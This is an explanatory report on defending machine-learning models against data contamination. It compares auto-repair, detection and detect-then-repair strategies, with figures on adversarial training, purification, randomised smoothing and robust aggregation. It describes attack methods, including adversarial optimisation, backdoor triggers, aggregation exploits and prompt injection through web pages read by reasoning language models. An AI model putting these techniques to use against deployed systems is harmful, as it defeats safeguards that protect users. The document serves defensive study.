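# Auto-repair, auto-detection and detect-then-repair: three strategies against data contamination in machine learning

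## What are the three strategies, and what do they defend against?

In machine learning security, data contamination is the deliberate corruption of the data that a model learns from or answers questions about. Engineers have three strategies against it. An auto-repair method tries to produce the right answer without deciding whether any data are corrupt. An auto-detection method flags suspect data but doesn't repair anything. A detect-then-repair method flags suspect data and uses the flag to make a repair. Wei and Liu (2024) made this distinction in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, a survey of attacks and defences for models that many computers train together. The strategies apply equally to a model on a single machine.

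### Evasion, poisoning and privacy leakage

A machine-learning model goes through two stages, training and inference. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a collection of examples, such as photographs of road signs labelled with the signs' names. In inference, the trained model names the signs in new photographs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes attacks by stage. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and most of the privacy attacks the report discusses happen afterwards.

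Evasion means altering an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example. In one well-known demonstration, researchers got past a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Most attacks are digital, and the attacker treats them as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ and a classifier $f$, the attacker looks for a nearby image $x'$ that solves

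$$\min_{x'} \|x - x'\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y^*, \; f(x') \neq f(x).$$

Here $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, or any wrong label if the attacker only wants to cause a mistake. The subscript $p$ determines how the change is measured. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel.

Such attacks can be very fast. In *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, Wei and Liu (2020) ran eleven of them on a classifier of small photographs, using 100 images that it had labelled correctly. The fastest took about a fiftieth of a second per image and succeeded on 85% of the images. The Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded on every image but took between six seconds and six minutes for each. In the paper's illustration, the classifier recognised a horse with 98.3% confidence before the attacks, but afterwards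 labelled it a bird or an aeroplane, depending on the attack.

Poisoning means corrupting training data, or the updates that participants send when they train a model jointly. Spam filters were an early target. An attacker sends spam stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence, and a filter that learns from it starts marking legitimate mail as junk. Vassilev and colleagues describe real campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's filter. They also describe Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after less than a day.

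A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. For example, an attacker adds a small patch to some training photographs of stop signs and relabels them "speed limit". The trained model classifies clean stop signs correctly but misclassifies any stop sign that carries the patch, which is called the trigger. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the inputs the model later receives.

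Privacy leakage is the disclosure of training data, or of facts about it, through a model's outputs, parameters or training updates. The simplest case is membership inference. A model usually makes smaller errors on the examples it trained on than on new ones. An attacker who has somebody's medical record can therefore submit it, measure the error, and guess that the record was in the training set if the error is below a threshold. If the training set consisted of patients with a rare disease, a correct guess reveals the person's diagnosis. "Contamination" is an odd word for privacy leakage, because nobody has corrupted anything.

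"Contamination" also has a different meaning in the study of language models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "any leakage of the evaluation data within the training data". This leakage requires no attacker, and it makes a model's test score overstate its ability. GPT-2's developers, for instance, found an average overlap of 3.2% between common test sets and the model's training text, counting shared runs of eight words. Membership inference, which is used in both subjects, can show whether a model has seen a test question before. From here on, this report uses "contamination" only in the security sense.

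### Two questions and a road sign

We can define the three strategies by whether a method decides what is contaminated and whether it returns a corrected answer, dataset or model. As an example, we use a photograph of a stop sign with stickers on it, which an undefended classifier reads as a speed limit, and assume that each defence works as its designers intended.

| Strategy | Decides what is contaminated? | Returns something corrected? | Result for the altered stop sign |
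|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | No | No | "Speed limit" |
| Auto-repair | No | Yes | "Stop" |
| Auto-detection | Yes | No | A warning and no usable label |
| Detect-then-repair | Yes | Yes | A warning, then "stop" |

Auto-repair is probably the best of the three strategies for the car. It treats every photograph the same way, clean or altered, and the car stops. But nobody learns that the sign has stickers on it, so the highway authority doesn't send anyone to clean it, and the next car, with a different classifier, may drive through.

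With auto-detection, the car gets a warning instead of a label. Withholding the label is called abstention, and its value depends entirely on what happens next. The software might brake, check a map that marks the junction, or hand control to the driver. Handing over control helps very little if the driver is asleep, even when the detection is correct.

After the warning, detect-then-repair also tries to fix the problem. The system might, for example, mask the stickers and classify what remains of the sign. To do this, it must first locate the part of the photograph that is wrong, an extra step called localisation. Localisation can also mean finding the poisoned examples in a training set or the neurons that carry a backdoor.

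### Where the division comes from, and how far to trust it

Wei and Liu describe the three classes in a single sentence in section 2.2.1 of their survey, with four works as examples. For auto-repair, they cite Aleksander Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For auto-detection, they cite feature squeezing, which compares the model's outputs on an input and on simplified copies of it, and a baseline by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel that treats low confidence as a warning. For detect-then-repair, they cite their own 2020 ensemble, a group of models that also works on cleaned copies of the input. They also list situations in which a problem can be detected but is hard to repair automatically.

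Four citations are thin support for a general classification, and they fit it unevenly. The Hendrycks–Gimpel baseline detects misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. An out-of-distribution input is far from anything in the training data, such as the photograph of an apple that a classifier of animals and vehicles labelled a bird. But in the same paragraph, the survey treats out-of-distribution data as a separate problem from contamination, best handled by flagging it and calling in a human expert. Half of the survey's evidence for the auto-detection class therefore comes from a related problem rather than from contamination itself.

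Their own ensemble is a stranger choice. In the introduction to the 2020 paper, Wei and Liu say the system should first correct as many adversarial examples as it can, then detect and filter out those it fails to correct. This is the reverse of the label they later gave it, detect-then-repair. For the system as a whole, the answer to both questions is still yes, but on this description the flag marks what repair has failed to fix and does not guide the repair.

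"Repair" also has to be read broadly. Elsewhere in the survey, Wei and Liu rightly call adversarial training "preventative", since nothing is broken when it begins. Auto-repair therefore has to include prevention, and covers any method that makes the model behave correctly under attack. The detection class is not clearly defined either. The survey's section on methods that only flag inputs includes MagNet, which pairs its detector with a "reformer", a network that reconstructs an input before it reaches the classifier.

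The largest gap is in coverage. The paper applies its three classes to "data contamination by evasion, poisoning, or by privacy leakages and model theft", but all four examples protect a finished model against inputs it receives at inference. Anyone classifying a defence against poisoning or leakage therefore has to justify the choice of class.

In poisoning, the suspect item may be a training example, a participant's update or a whole model, and the thing to correct is usually the model. Bagging trains several versions of a classifier on different random draws from the training data and combines their answers. A poisoned example may change some versions' answers without changing the combined answer. Bagging is auto-repair because it can limit the effect of poisoned examples without classifying any example as clean or poisoned. Testing a downloaded model for a backdoor without changing the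 model is auto-detection. Filtering out suspect examples and training on the rest is detect-then-repair.

Privacy leakage fits less well, because the training data are genuine and the harm comes from information getting out. Wei and Liu's table of threats also lists it separately from contamination. The two questions apply only if "contaminated" is read as "exposed" and "corrected" as "no longer exposed". On that reading, differential privacy is auto-repair, because it adds calibrated randomness so that no single record can change the result much, and it protects every record without first identifying which ones are at risk. A privacy audit, in which testers plant artificial records in the training data and measure how clearly they show up in the model's output, is auto-detection. Removing an exposed record's influence after such an audit would be detect-then-repair, although nobody can take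 back what has already leaked.

The classification is still useful. Its two questions are sounder than its examples because they concern only a method's output, and readers can answer them for defences the survey doesn't cover.

### Other ways to sort the same defences

*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues, 2020) divides defences differently, separating complete defences from those that only detect and reject adversarial examples. In effect, the division depends only on whether a defence produces a corrected result, so auto-repair and detect-then-repair fall into one class. For poisoning, that class contains both data sanitisation, which filters out suspect examples before training, and robust statistics, which the paper says does not attempt to detect poisoned samples. Engineers have good reason to distinguish the two, because only sanitisation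 produces a list of suspect examples to investigate, and that list may include clean ones.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) covers only poisoning and groups defences by stage. Some defences identify poisoned data or poisoned models, some repair a model after training, and some prevent the poison from taking effect during training. The three-strategy scheme counts prevention as repair rather than as a separate class. The paper's own repair class includes two of the three strategies. Some of its methods reconstruct the backdoor's trigger and then train the model to ignore it, which is detect-then-repair. Others prune dormant neurons or retrain on clean data without looking for a trigger, which is auto-repair.

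The NIST document groups mitigations by type of attack. For evasion, Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have proven resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification. The first two are auto-repair. Formal verification fits none of the three strategies, because it proves properties of a model's behaviour near a given input without flagging or changing anything.

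Grouping defenses by attack suits someone who knows which threat to expect. The three strategies are a more useful grouping for someone who must decide how the system will respond to an attack and whether it will alert anyone.

### Adaptive attackers and false alarms

Two ideas govern how much any reported result for these defences is worth. The first is the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Suppose a detector $D$ outputs 1 when it flags an image and 0 when it does not. The attacker adds a line to the earlier problem:

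$$\min_{x'} \|x - x'\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y^*, \; D(x') = 0.$$

The attacker now searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. If the detector checks whether the answer changes when the image is blurred, the attacker looks for stickers that produce the same wrong answer with and without blurring. Auto-repair has no detector $D$ to fool, so the attacker runs the search with the whole defended system in place of $f$. Having to fool a detector as well may force the attacker to make a larger and more visible change to the image. That would be a useful effect, but testing a defence against attacks designed before it existed will not show whether it has this effect.

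Much of the literature relied on such tests. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that researchers published after testing them against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke, including ten detectors in one study and thirteen defences in another. The field's usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still answers correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. A figure measured with particular attacks is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. Some methods instead offer a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change under any contamination up to a stated size. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against every attack within that size.

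Every detector has a true-positive rate, the share of contaminated items it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of clean items it flags. Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also causes more false alarms.

Even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the operator with false alarms, because contaminated items are usually rare. Suppose a classifier receives a million photographs, of which 100 are altered, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 95 altered photographs and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be genuine. For about half the warnings to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to drop to 0.01%. A commercial detector of phishing pages gives some idea of the real proportions. It passed pages it was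 uncertain about to human analysts, and Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers who examined 4,600 of these pages found 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. Most of the attackers' tricks were simple, such as cropping or blurring.

The effect of a false alarm depends on the strategy. Under auto-detection, each one loses an answer that would have been right or takes up an analyst's time. Under detect-then-repair, a clean photograph goes through an unnecessary repair step but may well still get the correct label. Auto-repair raises no alarms, so it has no false-positive rate to report, but it can still reduce accuracy on unaltered data, as adversarial training usually does. That loss affects every user, whether or not anyone attacks the model.

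## How can a model answer manipulated inputs correctly without identifying them?

Adversarial training changes the classifier before deployment, purification cleans each photograph before classification, and randomised smoothing takes a vote over the classifier's answers to noisy copies of the photograph. All three are auto-repair methods because they treat clean and altered photographs alike. There is some evidence that letting a language model reason for longer has a similar effect.

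Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. The usual attack limit is an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each brightness value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most people wouldn't notice a change this small.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make a model's average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that calculation:

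$$W_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[W_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an image drawn from the data, and $y$ for its correct label. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted alterations. The inner part, $W_\theta$, is the highest loss that any permitted alteration $\delta$ can cause for the current model. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of that loss, written $\mathbb{E}$.

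No formula gives the worst alteration, so the training program searches for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the limit and calculates which way to nudge each brightness value to increase the loss. Then it takes a small step of size $\alpha$ and pulls any value that has gone too far back inside the limit, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

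For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2. The outer update then adjusts the parameters as in ordinary training, to reduce the loss on the altered image with its correct label. The program attacks the updated model afresh for the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks aren't smooth enough for the theorem to apply exactly, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

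The inner search is the weak point. If it always found the worst permitted alteration, a loss near zero would guarantee that none could fool the model, but PGD may miss the worst one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjecture that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't do much better. This is good evidence about that family of attacks, but it isn't a proof.

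When the program saved computation by taking a single large step instead of several small ones, the network learned to handle the alterations this produced but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image.

The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 paper classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on clean images. The method's accuracy under attack has held up well on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In a version from late 2020, the method scored 44.04% under attack, while an ordinarily trained network scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Four other published defences on the list scored below 1.5% under attack.

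### The current record and its price

The best robust accuracy on this test is now 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, 98 of them built for the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, with ordinary models. The model with the best robust accuracy classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. It therefore makes nearly thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking, and an attacker can still make it fail on about a quarter of all images.

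That comparison is slightly unfair to the robust models because the best ordinary model has a different design, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. This reduced the average loss of clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 group from 12.01 percentage points to 7.59. For ImageNet, which contains larger and more varied photographs, each pair had the same architecture and the average loss was 8.52 points. Robustness papers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without that of a comparable ordinary model.

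Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set the record for robust accuracy in *MeanSparse* by improving a model that had already undergone adversarial training. They froze its parameters, measured the average value of each internal feature over the training set, and added a filter that replaces any value close to the average with the average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture's content but can be exploited by an attacker. The filter raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no change in clean accuracy. But it also makes the gradient zero near the average, which can make attacks that follow gradients look weaker than they are. The 1.57-point gain on CIFAR-10 therefore calls for some caution, but it shouldn't be dismissed, because the evaluation used AutoAttack,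 which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

The model with the record robust accuracy may not be the best choice either. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported a model with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% accuracy on clean images. Its robust accuracy is a third of a point below the record, but its clean accuracy is two points higher. Most of the gain over the previous best robust accuracy of 71.07% came from using a larger model and training it for longer, since a smaller version with a fifth of the training had scored 71.31%. Both versions also relied on generated training images. In a still shorter run, the smaller model's robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 57% when it trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 74% when nine in ten training images came from an image generator.

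More data and computing power probably won't close the gap with human performance. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of generated data and fitted curves to the results. Their best model saw 300 million generated images, took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train and reached 74%. The curves level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so the exact number means little, but it is clear enough that far more computation would be needed.

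In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered images that had fooled the model, and estimated that human accuracy on this test under attack is also around 90%. On pictures this small, a permitted alteration can make a horse stop looking like a horse. The benchmark still counts "horse" as the right answer, so some of the remaining errors are reasonable answers for the altered image.

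### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification cleans the input without changing the classifier. Early versions compressed or blurred the image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. This is an image generator that learns to turn noise into a realistic picture by gradually removing the noise.

Take a digitally altered photograph of a stop sign. DiffPure first adds random noise to it over a number of small steps. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), each step has the following form, with $a_t$ here standing for a number slightly below 1:

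$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{a_t}\,x_{t-1},\; (1-a_t)\mathbf{I}\right)$$

Each step scales down the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise. After $t^*$ steps the result is $\sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$, where $a$ is the product of all the $a_t$ and $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. An alteration of 8/255 of that range changes each value by at most 0.063, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much. The noise hides the attacker's pattern but leaves the outline of the sign visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and passes the result to the classifier.

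The number of steps matters because too little noise leaves the alteration in place and too much erases the picture's content, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains. *LightPure* (2024) puts the usual number at 7.5% to 15% of the steps needed to generate an image from scratch.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small alterations and found that they rarely reverse an alteration and more often smooth it into a weaker one. The output isn't the original photograph, but weakening the alteration can be enough for the classifier to assign the correct label.

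DiffPure's developers reported robust accuracy 11.31 points higher than earlier purifiers on CIFAR-10 and 15.63 points higher on a set of celebrity portraits. They measured these gains with an attack called BPDA, which calculates gradients as if any processing step that is hard to differentiate returned its input unchanged. This is nearly true of blurring or JPEG compression. But diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows, so the approximate gradients point in the wrong direction. Some of the reported gain may come from the weakness of the attack.

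A proper test of a purifier has to calculate gradients through every denoising step. It also has to average them over many runs, because the same photograph comes out differently each time. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 attack steps with 20 runs at each, or 4,000 gradient calculations per image. It cites several studies which found that even AutoAttack tends to overestimate how robust diffusion defences are, because their gradients are hard to follow. Comparing a purifier's ordinary AutoAttack score with the 75.28% for adversarial training would therefore favour the purifier.

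Purification has protected much less well against stronger attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked 64 images that a purified classifier had labelled correctly, within the usual limit of 8/255. After 100 steps, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. The sample was small and the defence was weakened to nine diffusion steps, so this result isn't a fair measure of DiffPure at full strength. Some errors were also caused by randomness rather than the attack. Even so, the test occupied two high-end processors for two days, which helps explain why researchers have relied on weaker tests.

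*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a 2026 survey, comes to a similar conclusion about the whole family. It describes attacks that break diffusion defences by following gradients through the full denoising chain, one segment at a time to save memory. It also lists two text purifiers, DiffuseDef and MaskPure, that no published adaptive attack has broken. Since the survey calls this line of attack "unaddressed", their record reflects a lack of testing more than their strength.

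Developers keep proposing successors, and they test the better ones more severely. *NADD* (2026), for instance, uses adaptive attacks that average over 20 random runs, and criticises an earlier purifier whose evaluation hid the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker. An attacker who knows the whole system would have those gradients. Purification probably does make attacks harder, but the early figures don't reliably show how much it protects. Some systems purify only the inputs that a detector flags, which makes them detect-then-repair systems.

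### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training and purification, randomised smoothing comes with a certificate. Start with any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, that gives the class $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\right], \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2\mathbf{I})$$

In practice, the system makes many noisy copies of the photograph, classifies each one and counts the votes. Let $p_A$ be the winning class's share and $p_B$ the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no alteration with an $L_2$ length below

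$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.25, and "stop" gets 90% of the votes. The most cautious assumption is that all the remaining votes go to "speed limit", which makes the radius $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$.

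The proof works because altering the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, which limits how quickly the winning label can lose votes. In the worst case, an alteration of length $r$ reduces the winner's share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. With an alteration of length 0.2, "stop" keeps at least $\Phi(1.28-0.8)$, or 68% of the votes. At 0.32 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the certificate covers only shorter alterations.

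A larger majority gives a larger radius, up to a point. With 99% of the votes, the radius is 0.58. Even if the classifier labels all 100,000 copies "stop", the true share might be slightly below 100%. At 99.9% confidence, it is above 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 0.95. A much larger radius requires more noise, so the classifier has to recognise signs in very grainy pictures. Developers usually train it on noisy images for this reason, but accuracy still suffers.

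These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values, three per pixel. An alteration of length 0.32 spread evenly over them changes each by about 1.5 levels out of 255, compared with 8 levels in the usual test. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of test images would be classified correctly under any alteration shorter than 0.5, which is about a third of a level per value when spread evenly over an image 224 pixels wide and high.

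The guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes, so a classifier that mistakes a clean stop sign for a speed limit sign can receive a certificate for that wrong answer. Wei and Liu point to work that connects such certificates with differential privacy. The mathematics is closely related because, in both cases, added noise limits how much a small change in the input can affect the output.

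### Longer reasoning in language models

Someone attacking a language model can write almost anything, so there is no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) tried a defence that doesn't depend on one. They gave OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more computation to work through a problem before answering. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, and the extra computation did not depend on the type of attack.

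In some tests, the attacker added text to an arithmetic problem to make the model give a particular wrong answer. In others, the attacker planted instructions in web pages that the model read while looking up a fact. In many of these settings, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer.

Longer reasoning helped much less with some requests for harmful content. A model that keeps checking its work on an arithmetic problem has a good chance of finding the definite answer, but there may be no definite answer to whether a cleverly worded request breaks a content policy. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues describe attacks that get a model to think less, and others, which they call "nerd sniping", that make it spend a lot of computation on useless calculations without becoming any safer.

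This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one company testing two of its own models, both from 2024. It is also hard to classify under the three strategies. If a model's reasoning mentions that a web page contains a planted instruction and the model then ignores the instruction, the system has detected the attack. But unless somebody reads the reasoning or the model reports what it found, the user sees only a correct answer, as with auto-repair.

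### When the alteration is larger, or of another kind

The image defences all depend on an assumption about what the attacker can change. Some limit is unavoidable because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every brightness value by more than half the full range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square.

Protection can fall quickly once alterations exceed the limit. Mądry and colleagues found that a network for handwritten digits lost accuracy sharply just past its training limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, PGD training scored 46.95% at the standard limit of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it reuses gradients scored 40.23% at 8/255 but zero at 16/255.

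The kind of alteration matters as much as its size. Wei and Liu describe weak protection against unfamiliar attacks as a widely recognised problem with adversarial training. Some protection does carry over, since the digit network also resisted many attacks measured by $L_2$ distance. But an attacker can change a few pixels by a large amount instead of changing all of them slightly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested this by changing up to 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, both on networks trained for the usual $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ limits and on networks trained for few-pixel attacks. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, the paper's new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an established one failed, and the reverse happened in 263, so using either attack alone would have overstated how robust the networks were.

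Stickers on a stop sign fall outside all of these assumptions. Training against pixel changes of 8 levels doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand a patch that turns red into black. Purification noise strong enough to hide a faint pattern won't hide a sticker, and a diffusion model may well draw the sticker back in because real signs sometimes have them.

A sticker covering 5% of a CIFAR-10 photograph affects about 150 brightness values. If it changes each by half the full range, the alteration has an $L_2$ length of about 6.2, nearly twenty times the smoothing radius of 0.32. Beyond that radius, smoothing no longer guarantees the correct answer, though the vote might still be "stop". The system calculates the certificate from the photograph it receives, including the sticker, so if the model classifies most of the noisy copies as "speed limit", the system will certify that answer.

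## How can a model be freed of poisoning that is never located?

A defender who doesn't know which examples are bad can limit how much a small number of examples can change the model. Robust averages do this when several participants train a model jointly, and voting does it when separate models learn from separate parts of the data. If a finished model may already carry a backdoor, engineers can retrain it or remove parts of it without looking for the backdoor. All of these methods are auto-repair, but only voting comes with a certificate that a limited amount of poisoning can't change a particular answer.

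### Five numbers

Suppose five people measure the same object and report 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean and the median are both 10. If the person who measured 12 reports 1,000 instead, the mean rises to 207.6 but the median stays at 10. If the person who measured 8 reports 1,000 instead, the median moves to 11, which is still an honest measurement. Two false reports can raise the median no higher than 12, but three can set it to any value.

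A single liar can set the mean to any value. If the other four reports are 8, 9, 10 and 11, a liar who knows them can make the mean exactly 50 by reporting 212. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same is true of any weighted average in which every report has a nonzero weight. They note that giving the liar a weight of zero would solve the problem, but someone would first have to identify the liar. The median doesn't require this. However, it gives an honest report of 1,000 no more influence than a false one, which causes problems later.

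### Robust averages in joint training

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a model together without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to all participants, and each uses its own data to calculate an update, a list of proposed changes to the parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result and starts another round. Researchers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether because of malice or a broken machine.

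The simplest robust rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the proposed changes separately for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 1,000, dropping one at each end gives an average of 10.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested both rules on handwritten digits divided at random among 40 machines. On two of the machines, they replaced every label with nine minus the correct digit. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, so both rules recovered nearly all of the loss.

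Some loss is unavoidable. If each of $m$ machines holds $n$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of the machines is Byzantine, Yin and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee an error in the parameters smaller than roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

The second term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the first is the price of not knowing whom to trust.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one participant's whole update and ignores the rest. An obvious way to select it would be to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can exploit this. One sends an absurdly distant update, which drags the average of all the updates away from the honest ones. The other sends exactly that average, which wins because an average always has the smallest total squared distance. Krum therefore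 gives each update $V_i$ a score based only on its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

If there are $n$ participants and at most $f$ attackers, $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$, and the rule selects the update with the lowest score. An attacker no longer benefits from an accomplice's distant update. The selected update may still be an attacker's, but the proof limits how far it can be from the honest ones.

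The table gives the largest number of attackers that each rule can tolerate.

| Rule | Condition | 4 participants | 6 participants | 40 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No attackers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $f < n/2$ | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping $f$ values at each end | $f < n/2$ | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Krum | $2f + 2 < n$ | 0 | 1 | 18 |

No rule can withstand poisoning by half or more of the participants, because if half agree on one model and half on another, the server cannot determine which half is honest.

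These limits are optimistic, because Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median also requires the number of machines to be large compared with the number of parameters. Their experiment, with 40 machines and thousands of parameters, doesn't meet this requirement, and neither would a modern neural network trained by a few hospitals. The median may still work in such cases, as it did in the experiment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

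### When honest participants differ

Robust averages work best when honest updates resemble one another. Suppose 51 of 101 honest participants hold the number 1 and the other 50 hold −1. The mean is about 0.01, but the median is 1, and Krum also returns 1. In effect, both rules ignore nearly half of the participants even though nobody is attacking.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a version of this example and show that the same thing happens in training. They divided handwritten digits among 20 honest participants so that each had different digits, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned little more than the two or three most common digits.

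An attacker can make this worse without sending anything false. In what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, every attacker copies the update of the same honest participant, so that participant's data count several times. When five of the 25 participants were attackers and participants' data differed, accuracy was 92.73% with plain averaging, 64.27% with the median and 37.33% with Krum. Examining the updates wouldn't expose the attackers, because each update is genuine.

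Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, explain the failure with a single number, $\kappa$. Let $F$ be the rule's output and $\bar{x}$ the average of the $n-f$ honest updates. The rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, whatever the attackers send,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is zero when there are no attackers, but the median and Krum have a $\kappa$ of around 1 or higher even then. In the example with 1 and −1, the spread is about 1 and so is the median's squared error. The trimmed mean does better because its $\kappa$ shrinks to zero as the number of attackers does.

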